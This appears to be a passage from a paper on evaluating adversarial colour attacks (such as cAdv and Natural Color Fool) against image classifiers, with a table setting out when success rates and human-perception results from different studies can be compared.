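If every paper reran the same reference attack, readers could see how hard each paper's conditions were, but they could not use that attack's results to convert the success rates of other attacks. The same change in conditions can affect two attacks very differently. Among the colour attacks, cAdv's success rate was more than two thirds lower under Fazlija and colleagues' conditions than under Yuan and colleagues', while Natural Color Fool's was almost unchanged.

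The table shows which results can be compared directly, assuming their success rates use the same denominator and define success the same way.

| Comparison | Success rates | Human results |
|---|---|---|
| One attack at two settings in one study | Sound | Sound; together they give two points on the attack's curve |
| Two attacks in one study, with the same victim, photographs, access and human check | Sound, if both had similar time or numbers of attempts | Sound; if neither attack is better on both counts, match the success rates and test again |
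| Two attacks in one study, only one of which had access to the victim | Shows what each attacker achieved, not which method is better | Sound for the images produced |
| Two papers with the same victim and human check | Only large gaps, and only if neither paper selected easy or hard photographs | Roughly, if both papers report ratings of untouched images |
| Two papers with different victims and the same human check | Not sound | Describes those images only, since a harder victim forces larger changes |
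| Two papers with different human checks | Only the model's errors, if the victim and photographs match | Not sound |
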